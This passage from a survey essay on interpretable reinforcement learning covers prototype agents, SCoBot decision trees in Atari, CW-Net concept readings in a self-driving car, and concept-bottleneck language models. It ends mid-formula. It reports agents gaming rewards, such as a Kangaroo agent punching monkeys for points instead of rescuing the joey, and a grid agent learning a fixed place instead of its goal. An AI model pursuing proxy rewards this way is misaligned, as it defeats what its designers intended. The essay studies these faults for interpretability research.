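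The lay summary of *This State Looks Like That* also describes ProtoSAC's explanations as more faithful than those of black-box agents. The mixture makes each prototype's contribution part of the computation, which is an advantage over a post-hoc explanation. Equal reward is not evidence for the rest of the claim, which depends on whether the states in a cluster share the features a person would assume they share. The prototypes also explain only what the agent does in a kind of state. They don't explain why the agent expects that action to earn reward, because that estimate comes from the critic during training and the prototypes are in the actor.

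### Do prototypes help people foresee failures?

Besides measuring reward, Kenny and colleagues ran a user study of PW-Net. It did better than standard explanation methods or a black box at helping participants match their trust to the agent's reliability and perform their task. Vamshi and Yang describe this finding as evidence that human-chosen prototypes let people predict both successes and failures, and they ran their own study to test whether automatic prototypes do the same.

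Two groups of 25 people each saw the same 20 scenes from Car Racing. Ten came from the ordinary game, where the car drove safely, and ten from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed. One group saw pictures of the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned to drive fast from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

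Both groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. On the modified ones, the group with prototypes gave lower safety ratings, which were closer to what happened, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. This is useful because a person supervising a car most needs a warning in situations its training did not cover.

However, the design allows a simpler explanation. Every ordinary scene was safe and every modified scene ended in failure, so participants could have rated them all correctly just by noticing which ones looked unusual. Pictures of ordinary driving would help them do that, whether or not the network uses those pictures. The study could have tested this by showing a third group random frames from the ordinary game. If that group had done equally well, the benefit would have come from showing people what normal driving looks like. The text for the black-box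 group may also have encouraged confidence by mentioning millions of simulations.

Vamshi and Yang also asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. Participants rated automatic and human-chosen prototypes similarly for accelerating and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings measure how well a picture illustrates an action. A network could have a convincing picture of braking as its prototype and still brake for a different reason.

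*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls for studies of agents to measure what people do with an explanation, such as whether they can find a fault in the agent's behavior or work with it as a team. These measures would show whether prototypes are useful more reliably than five-point ratings do. They would not show that prototypes are faithful, because an inaccurate explanation can also help people. A warning that the car drives badly on unfamiliar roads might have improved the ratings in this study as much as the prototypes did, without describing any part of the network's computation.

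Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants the prototypes of a different agent that drives the same track but fails in different places. If people predicted failures equally well with the wrong agent's prototypes, their success could not have depended on what the prototypes show about the agent they were judging. For the same reason, the test scenes would have to include unfamiliar roads that the agent handles safely and ordinary bends where it crashes.

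## Can an agent act through objects and relations, and does that reveal a wrong goal?

A prototype agent shows which stored state the current one resembles, but not which part of the state mattered. An agent that acts on named objects and the relations between them can provide a more specific explanation, for example that it steered right because a flag was more than 15 pixels away. Explanations like this could help people catch an agent that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

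Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such agents for Atari video games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used one of these Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) to discover a fault in how trained agents play Pong.

### From the screen to a decision

A SCoBot turns the latest frames of the game, $s$, into an action, $a$, in three steps:

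$$s \to \Omega \to \Gamma \to a.$$

The first step produces $\Omega$, a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as type, position and color. The second produces $\Gamma$, a list of relations such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. People write the functions that compute these relations, so they can read and change those functions. In the third step, an action selector picks a button to press. During training, the selector is a small neural network, because networks learn easily from reward. The VIPER algorithm then copies the network into a decision tree, in which each branching point compares one number with a threshold.

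In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. Delfosse and colleagues traced one decision through the tree and found that the agent steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels to the skier's right, so the gap between the flags was even further right. A person could confirm this by looking at the screen.

In a bird classifier, the value labeled "red beak" is a network's estimate and can carry information about more than the beak. A SCoBot's distance is only the difference between two coordinates, so if the coordinates are right, the distance is correctly named. But an agent can still use a correctly named variable in place of the one it ought to use, as happened in Pong.

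### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER because decision trees are hard to train from reward. It starts from a trained network and repeats four steps:

1. The current tree plays several games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. The network labels every state that came up with the action it would have taken.
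3. VIPER adds these states to those from earlier rounds and draws a training sample, favoring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, it keeps the best tree. Because the tree itself plays, the training data include the states that its own mistakes lead to. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

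where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose that the worst action costs 0.01 points when the ball is far away and 1 point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER then draws the second state 100 times as often.

This weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER reached a perfect score of 21 in Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

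Software can check a tree much more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues tested a 31-node tree on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree had played perfectly in trials, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so copying the network into a tree had introduced the flaw. The researchers added one branching point at the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the tree would never lose, given a minimum ball speed and a start in the upper half of the screen.

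Training a readable policy directly from reward avoids copying errors. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each action has its own set of if-then rules, and the action's expected reward is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. Agents using these rules matched or exceeded three standard neural methods, but only on seven classic tasks that are simpler than most Atari games.

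### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games and compared them with agents that play from pixels. Each agent trained on 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three runs. In the guided version, people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Pixel agent | Human |
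|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots at least matched the pixel agents on all nine games and beat them on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The unguided scores roughly support this, but the guided SCoBot lost to the pixel agent in Boxing by 21 points. The tie in Skiing is also weak support, since both agents scored below random play (−17,098).

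The pixel agents were also weak. On an older version of the games, the same method scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, many times its scores in the table. The newer version is harder because it sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. Delfosse and colleagues also trained the pixel agents on the newer version without reward clipping, a standard step that limits the size of each reward, because SCoBots did not use it. These agents trained on only a tenth of the 200 million frames used for the agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). The nine games therefore show that SCoBots can keep up with a pixel agent early in training, but not that they can match a strong one.

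### What the scores leave out

Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots nearly perfect object data from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to find objects in an image. To imitate a less reliable detector, they made 5% of detections fail and shifted positions by a few pixels, which noticeably lowered the score only in Kangaroo. But they ran this test on the neural version of the agents, not on the decision trees. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) extends the design toward a learned object detector. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), which makes an agent's choice between learned skills readable, still supplied the object data. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games so that they provide such data directly. This makes research easier but postpones the problem of detecting objects, which any agent with a camera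 would face.

People also had to choose the concepts. For Pong, they removed the opponent, all colors and several actions. For Kangaroo, they kept only the two nearest objects. Guided SCoBots trained for 7.6 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for pixel agents and 12.5 for unguided SCoBots. These times exclude the experts' work and the detection of objects in images.

Without the relations, tree-based agents performed worse on six games and neural agents on only one. A network can subtract one coordinate from another, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs many branches to approximate a relation such as "the ball is above the paddle".

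The added rewards make some comparisons unfair. In Skiing, an agent receives its reward for passing between flags only at the end of a run, so it struggles to learn which moves earned the points. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this and raised the score to −6,530. The pixel agents received neither reward, although the designers could have calculated both from the game's memory and given them to those agents too. The guided SCoBot's lead in Skiing may come more from the added rewards than from the concepts.

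Some games do not fit the concepts at all. In MsPacman, the player moves through a maze, so the straight-line distance to a dot is a poor guide when a wall is in between. Delfosse and colleagues left mazes to future work.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other player misses. An unguided SCoBot played well, but its tree selected actions using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, they measured a correlation above 99% between the positions of that paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide to the ball's height.

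They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBot and the pixel agent fell to the level of random play. Before this test, the pixel agent had seemed to play for sensible reasons, because importance maps (post-hoc pictures of the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice) had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps correctly marked the opponent as important but did not show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

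The pixel agent had never seen a screen without an opponent, so it might have failed when the opponent was hidden because the image was unfamiliar. A second variation avoids this problem by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. Blüml and colleagues explain that the program does this by overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. The screen looks normal, and a player who tracks the ball should do at least as well as before, but the agents still got worse.

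Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and its score in the ordinary game did not fall (17.5, compared with 17.2 before). Bastani and colleagues' tree had already played perfectly in 2018 with inputs that described only the ball and the player's own paddle.

The tree exposed only the SCoBot's shortcut. It suggested where to look for a similar fault in the pixel agent, but confirming that fault required the modified games. The discovery also required a person to find it odd that the SCoBot compared the paddles, and then to study how the opponent moved.

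### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Trained agents instead punch monkeys on the bottom floor because that earns more points. The unguided SCoBot scored 2,777, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving toward the joey. Guided SCoBots then completed the level every time and scored 4,050. But the added reward contained much of the solution, because the agent earned it by moving up and by moving left on some floors and right on others, which is the route to the top. Named objects made this reward easy to write, but people could have discovered the problem by watching the agent play, without reading its tree.

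The Pong agent scored points as intended but relied on a cue that could disappear, while the Kangaroo agent maximized a reward that did not match the designers' intentions. Neither clearly learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. A clearer example comes from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which trains decision trees directly from reward. Its agent had to reach a goal square in a small grid while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. The tree showed that the agent had learned to reach a fixed place instead of the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested. Black-box agents failed the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading them.

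An agent that acts on objects can still have such faults. Blüml and colleagues changed Atari games in ways that should make them no harder for a person, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games and then played a changed version, and their scores rose in 13 of the games. SCoBots' scores fell by about 20% over a larger set of changes, the smallest drop of any agent tested. SCoBots did well with new colors, which hardly affect a list of objects. But when the rules or movements changed, all the object-based agents, including SCoBots, did much worse in most games.

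### Small trees for mazes, and how readable they are

People can find a wrong goal in a tree only if the tree is small enough to read. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a shallow tree can be optimal in one kind of task. In a maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions, some tree of depth

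$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

takes the agent to the goal by a shortest path from any starting point. The notation means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Each branching point may test a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates.

In two dimensions, the proof extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely free or completely blocked, so an agent in a free rectangle can walk to any of its corners. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest path always runs from corner to corner, so a standard algorithm can calculate each corner's distance to the goal in advance. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the possibilities, then picks the corner that gives the shortest total route.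 A corner 5 steps away with 8 steps remaining, 13 in total, is better than one 3 steps away with 12 remaining, 15 in total.

The proof assumes a known map and box-shaped obstacles, and its $2^d$ term doubles with each added dimension. Mansour and colleagues say it remains unknown how much capability, if any, an agent would lose by being interpretable in Go, chess and Atari.

Kohler and colleagues object that the proof assumes a tree is readable. The objection is reasonable even in two dimensions. With 100 obstacles, about 16 tests are enough to find the agent's rectangle, so a single decision is easy to follow. But the lines create about 40,000 rectangles, too many for anyone to read the whole tree and check what the agent would do in each one.

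Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation after another. They use the time it takes to compute an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the program's size to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Trees were fast but could be larger than small neural networks. No type of policy offered the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small network did best on a lunar landing task and a tree did best in Pong. None of their readable policies could solve Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the state. Neither measure shows whether people understand the variables correctly, because a program with misleading variable names runs just as fast.

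### Concepts estimated from observations

Other agents use a network to estimate concepts from what they observe, as concept bottlenecks for images do. This is useful in teams, where each agent has to judge what the others are doing. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), an agent's action depends only on its own concept estimates. If two agents collide, a person can compare their estimates to see which one misjudged its teammate's position. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained teams of up to five robots to play tag, and its concept policies did better than ordinary ones in simulation and with real robots. It also found a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among its own designs, which can include a residual channel for unnamed information that SCoBots lack.

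*Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss from adding a concept bottleneck to agents that play the board game Go. One agent won every game against the program GnuGo. To test which concepts mattered, the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept was active. Doing this for a concept active in 15% of positions cut the win rate to 51.8%, but doing it for the most common concept, active in 33%, cut the rate by only 9.4 points. The test shows in which positions good moves matter most, but neither it nor labels such as "C16" explain what the concepts mean.

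Learned concepts also need labels, and an agent may pass through millions of states in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by alternating between learning concepts and learning actions. The agent plays for a while, and the method keeps a varied sample of the states it visited. Several concept networks then estimate the concepts in each state, and the method requests labels where they disagree most. It trains the main concept network on those labels, then freezes it while the rest of the agent learns from reward. With 5,000 labeled states for Pong and 3,000 for Boxing, the agents earned nearly as much reward as agents that received the true concept values. An earlier method used 10 million labels for Pong and 15 million for Boxing. Estimating the concepts therefore reduced reward only slightly, but the comparison did not include a black-box agent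 that plays from pixels without concepts.

The labels in these tests came from the games' software. When Ye and colleagues took the labels from GPT-4o instead, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward on two simple grid tasks but less than 25% on the other three, including Pong and Boxing. Newer models can probably read positions from an image more accurately.

Accurate labels might not prevent the fault that Delfosse and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues based their Pong concepts on Bastani and colleagues' list, which leaves out the opponent. But their concept network takes the whole screen as input, so it could learn to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In the ordinary game, this estimate would be almost perfect, and the agent's explanation would mention only the ball. Removing the opponent from the concept list worked for SCoBots because they read the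 ball's position directly from the game's memory. With a learned concept network, researchers would have to hide or freeze the opponent again and check whether the estimated ball position was still correct.

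## What do a self-driving car's concept readings explain?

A misleading explanation does little harm when a Pong agent estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, but the same fault in a self-driving car could mislead the person who has to take over the wheel. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept layer added to the driving software of a real car. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, shows the driver readings such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" while the car drives itself. The team came from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

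### Ranking trajectories by concept values

The car's perception software lists the objects around it. From this list, a motion planner proposes several candidate trajectories, or paths the car could follow next. An encoder combines the scene with each candidate $i$ into a list of features $z_i$. In the original planner, a final layer gives each candidate a reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving, so trajectories closer to what a person would do get higher rewards.

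CW-Net keeps all of this except the final layer, much as PW-Net did for game-playing agents. In its place are a concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad \text{chosen trajectory} = \arg\max_i\, r'_i.$$

Here $c_i$ contains one value for each concept. Training adjusts both new layers at once to make the concept values match labels for the type of scene and to make the rewards favor the trajectory the original planner would have chosen.

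The new reward layer receives only the concept values, so those values determine which trajectory the car chooses. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, concludes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is true of the values in the concept layer, but it holds for the named concepts only if each value measures the concept it is named after.

The choice also depends on a comparison that the driver never sees. Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead, the candidate trajectories are to brake or to drive on, and the reward layer adds up weighted concept values. If "Approaching stopped vehicle" had the same value for both candidates, it would add the same amount to both rewards and not affect the choice. It can favor braking only if its values differ. They might be 4 for braking and 2 for driving on, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 88%. The car then brakes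 because of this difference, even though the stopped vehicle is there in both cases. The dashboard shows only the 98% for the chosen trajectory.

### Good driving from poor labels

Kenny and colleagues tested both planners in nuPlan, a large set of simulated driving scenes. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public contest, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net had almost no effect on driving performance. Scores changed by less than 1%, except for two error measures that improved by slightly more.

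The concept classifier was much less successful. On scenes held back from training, its mean accuracy was 54%. Averaged across concepts, it found 77% of the real cases (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). The mean F1 score, which combines the two on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.31, and the score for "close to cyclist" was 0.

The planner drove well on concept readings that were often wrong, and the most likely reason is that the values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. This is an inference, but several features of the design support it. Training optimized the values to reproduce the original planner's choices as well as to match the labels. As the formulas are written, the reward layer also receives unbounded scores, which leaked more information than probabilities did when Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in image classifiers.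 Finally, the labels describe types of scene, while the planner has to choose between trajectories within one scene. Some of the named concepts could vary with the trajectory, since one path may bring the car closer to another vehicle, but a value that described only the scene would be the same for every trajectory and couldn't help rank them.

Other explanations are less worrying. Many classification errors may not affect driving, because the car still slows down if the planner confuses one reason for slowing with another. Some apparent false alarms may be correct detections that are missing from the labels. CW-Net also gets its candidates from the original planner, so if most of them are safe, even a poor ranking will do little damage. Picking candidates at random in the same simulation would show how much the ranking matters.

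Researchers could test whether the values carry extra information by working out the correct value of every concept for each candidate trajectory, training a new reward layer on those values and repeating the simulation. If the driving scores stayed the same, the named concepts would be enough to drive on, but if they fell, CW-Net's own values must have contained something else that the planner needed. An easier test would be to round CW-Net's values to yes or no and retrain the reward layer, but it would detect only information in the exact size of the values. Kenny and colleagues reported neither test in 2024.

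### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran the road tests on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A screen showed a map of the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept readings as percentages. In three situations, the driver misunderstood why the car had stopped.

In one case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the reading for "Close to another vehicle" was high, and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them by hand and turned self-driving back on, the reading fell and the car drove off. The reading also tracked speed closely enough to predict when the car would stop and start.

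This is good evidence against the driver's theory, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. But Kenny and colleagues used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the original planner drove the car and the concept classifier ran alongside it without influencing the trajectory. The readings were therefore a post-hoc explanation. They may have correctly identified what the planner was responding to, but they could not have caused the stop, so this case is no evidence that CW-Net's concepts control the car.

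In another situation, the car always braked beside a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept readings. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, and that the explanation was causally faithful even though it misdescribed what was on the road.

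Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation but did not test CW-Net's, because the researchers did not change the concept value. They could have set "Approaching stopped vehicle" to the same low value for every candidate trajectory and checked whether the planner still stopped the car. Even if the car had driven on, the concept's name might be wrong. Training rewarded the value for helping to reproduce the planner's braking, so it could have become a general signal to brake. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it treats a scene as similar to those with stopped vehicles. An engineer who wants to fix the fault still has to find out what in the scene triggered it.

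The cyclist case is the most worrying of the three because the car seemed to be working. It stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, yet the "Close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. When the driver noticed this, they began to turn on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system overruled it and stopped the car.

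CW-Net covers only the planner, and here the planner did not control the car, so even a perfect account of it could not have explained the stop. A driver would also need to know when another system has taken over, which the concept readings do not show.

The low reading gave the driver good reason to be careful, but it did not reveal the cause. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) credits the explanations with revealing that the planner was not properly set up to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) more carefully reports that the display raised doubts and investigators established the cause afterward. A classifier that never correctly detects cyclists gives a low reading whether or not the planner takes them into account. In this car, the classifier and the planner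 probably failed for the same reason, because the classifier works from features of a planner that had no suitable input for cyclists. But Kenny and colleagues also suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists or that their training loss worked badly. Either fault could keep the reading low in a car whose planner handled cyclists well.

### Do the readings help people predict the car?

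Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanation of each event, and a control group saw a generic explanation. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken view. Mean agreement was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

The effect is large, but the study's design made it easy to achieve. The driver was wrong in all three situations, and CW-Net's explanation went against the driver's view each time, so participants who always believed the screen would have done well. With so many false alarms, CW-Net must sometimes give a misleading reading when the driver is right, but the study included no such case. A fairer test would include both kinds of case and measure whether people can tell when to trust the readings.

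The studies in the *Nature* version came closer to measuring prediction. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analyzed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a stronger baseline than a generic explanation because it is useful in itself. The researchers reported that the explanations improved predictions of the car's behavior, including during surprising events. However, a person was driving when the team recorded the larger study's public-road scenes, so the concept readings were not controlling the car.

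None of these studies shows that CW-Net prevents crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes the system as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited range of situations. The Rundown also reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A driver with a second or two to react may not have that time.

### Overriding a Go agent's concepts

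Experiments on *Prism*, the agent that plays Go through a concept bottleneck, routinely include the intervention missing from the cone case. The method sorts the encoder's features into 64 clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. The part of the agent that chooses a move receives only the number of the current cluster. In each of 500 board positions, the experiment replaced that number with five alternatives, one at a time. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 overrides.

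This result is less informative than it seems in one respect, because the design already guarantees that the concept determines the choice among legal moves. The agent always plays its top-rated legal move for a cluster, so it amounts to a table with 64 rows, each ranking the moves. An override changes the move whenever the two rows put different legal moves first, so the 69.4% measures how much the rows differ.

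The design rules out the kind of leakage that is likely in CW-Net. A cluster number carries at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, and there is no graded value that could encode more. The only things about the board that affect the agent's choice are its cluster and which moves are legal.

Playing random moves in the 15.4% of positions where concept C16 was active cut the agent's win rate from 100% to 51.8%, but the same test on most other concepts lowered it by less than five percentage points. These results could help an engineer decide which positions to study first. CW-Net has no comparable measurement of how much the driving depends on each concept.

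But *Prism*'s concepts, though discrete, are not readable. They are labeled only with numbers, and they vary with the clustering's random starting points. Groupings from different starting points had an agreement score of only 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. A second measure, which gives less weight to differences at the edges of clusters, gave 0.587, so some structure persists. Still, a person who worked out what concept C16 meant in one run might find no matching concept in the next.

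The agent's wins are also weak evidence that its concepts capture strategy. The same paper describes another Go agent whose encoder put every position it met during play into a single concept. That agent had no information about the board beyond which moves were legal, yet it won 98% of its games. Its opponent was GnuGo on a small 7-by-7 board, where a fixed pattern of play could evidently win. A bottleneck might greatly reduce the win rate against a better opponent even if it doesn't against this one.

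In the Atari game Breakout, where the player has to keep a bouncing ball in play, the method reduced the agent's average reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. The clusters grouped frames that looked alike even if the ball was moving in different directions, so the agent lacked the information to choose which way to move.

Driving is more like Breakout than Go in this respect, because the right trajectory depends on speeds and distances that change continuously. A planner given only a few yes-or-no concepts would probably drive much worse than the original. CW-Net's driving scores hardly changed, which is a further reason to suspect that its graded values contain details of speed and distance that names such as "Close to another vehicle" don't cover.

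## What does a readable layer cost a language model?

CW-Net only has to rank a few trajectories, but a language model chooses every token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. People could not write a list of concepts that would determine all of those choices. Designers can give the model an easier task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, or let it use information that the concepts don't cover. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried both with a design called CB-LLM.

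### Classifying text through concepts

CB-LLM adds a concept layer to an existing language model. For the classification version, Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts that fit each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model scored how close each training text was in meaning to each concept. The concept layer learns to reproduce those scores, and a weighted sum with few nonzero weights turns its output into a class.

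The table compares CB-LLM with RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained further on the same tasks. The last column shows results for CB-LLM with an added step that corrects the concept scores before training.

| Task | Black box (%) | CB-LLM (%) | CB-LLM, corrected scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST2) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
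| News, four topics (AG News) | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories (DBpedia) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it uses each training text's class label to do so. If ChatGPT listed a concept under one class and a training text belongs to another, the correction sets that concept's score to zero. A favorable review that complains about the prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". The concept layer learns to detect something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which is more useful for predicting the class but less faithful to the concept's name. VLG-CBM had a similar fault when it ran its detector for each concept only on images of chosen classes.

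Some of the corrections are probably right. A review that calls a restaurant "not overpriced at all" is worded like the concept but should score zero on it. So the true loss from using the concepts as named is between almost nothing and the one to five points in the uncorrected column.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each concept's name fit the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier type of concept model. This test can't detect the fault in the labels, because the texts that most activate "overpriced" would be angry reviews about prices whether or not the label had that fault.

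Deleting a concept is more informative. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced", the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews in the test set. A separate language model labeled 79% of these reviews as describing something overpriced. In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" variable was responding to something else, such as general annoyance.

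### Writing text with a few named switches

For text generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and used each dataset's class labels as the concepts. The news model, for example, has only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology). Four topics aren't enough to determine the next word, so the model also has an unsupervised layer of unnamed variables alongside the concept layer, and the final layer uses both.

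The unnamed variables keep the text fluent, but the final layer could rely on them and ignore the concepts. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to guess the topic from the unnamed variables, while training those variables to make it fail. If $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to topic $j$, the unnamed variables are under pressure to minimize

$$\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

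which is lowest when all topics look equally likely. This is called adversarial training, as is the defense against image noise, but here the opponent is a classifier that looks for concept information.

To test the concepts, they set one to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens with the model, and used another classifier to check whether the text fit the chosen concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when an ordinary Llama 3 assigns the text a lower probability.

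| Dataset | Steering success, without → with adversarial training (%) | Perplexity, black box | Perplexity, without → with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 57 → 82 | 84.7 | 59.2 → 116.2 |
| Yelp | 69 → 95 | 6.6 | 12.4 → 13.0 |
| AG News | 52 → 85 | 12.5 | 17.9 → 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 21 → 76 | 41.5 | 35.1 → 37.6 |

Adversarial training clearly increased the concepts' influence. It had little effect on fluency except on film reviews, where perplexity almost doubled. On Yelp, the concept model's perplexity was also about twice the black-box model's. Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because broken text can reach a perplexity of around 500.

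However, this kind of perplexity is a poor measure of capability. Dull or repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict, and the score doesn't show whether the model can still answer factual questions or solve problems. The results show that a language model can have a few working switches and still write passable text, but the switches explain little of that text. A "sport" switch can't explain why the model wrote one sentence about a match rather than another, so the unnamed variables must determine most of those choices. These variables may also still encode the topic in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

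A few named variables can still be useful. Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with four, two that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that produce harmless and toxic replies. It recognized harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. Anyone who can set the variables can also turn on the toxic replies.

### Steerling's exact sum

Steerling-8B has far more concepts and learns them from the start of training. Madsen and colleagues gave it 33,732 known concepts, each with a name and labeled examples, and 101,196 unknown concepts, which are variables it learns without labels. It is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Because it is trained on text with masked tokens, masking a word in the prompt to see what changes gives it input similar to its training data.

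An ordinary network of 32 layers first turns the text into a list of features, $h$. The concept module then writes $h$ as

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

Here $\hat k$ is the known part. Each known concept has its own direction, which is a list of numbers as long as $h$, and $\hat k$ adds up these directions, weighted by how strongly the model detects each concept. The unknown concepts form $\hat u$ in the same way, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. If $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$, that token's score is

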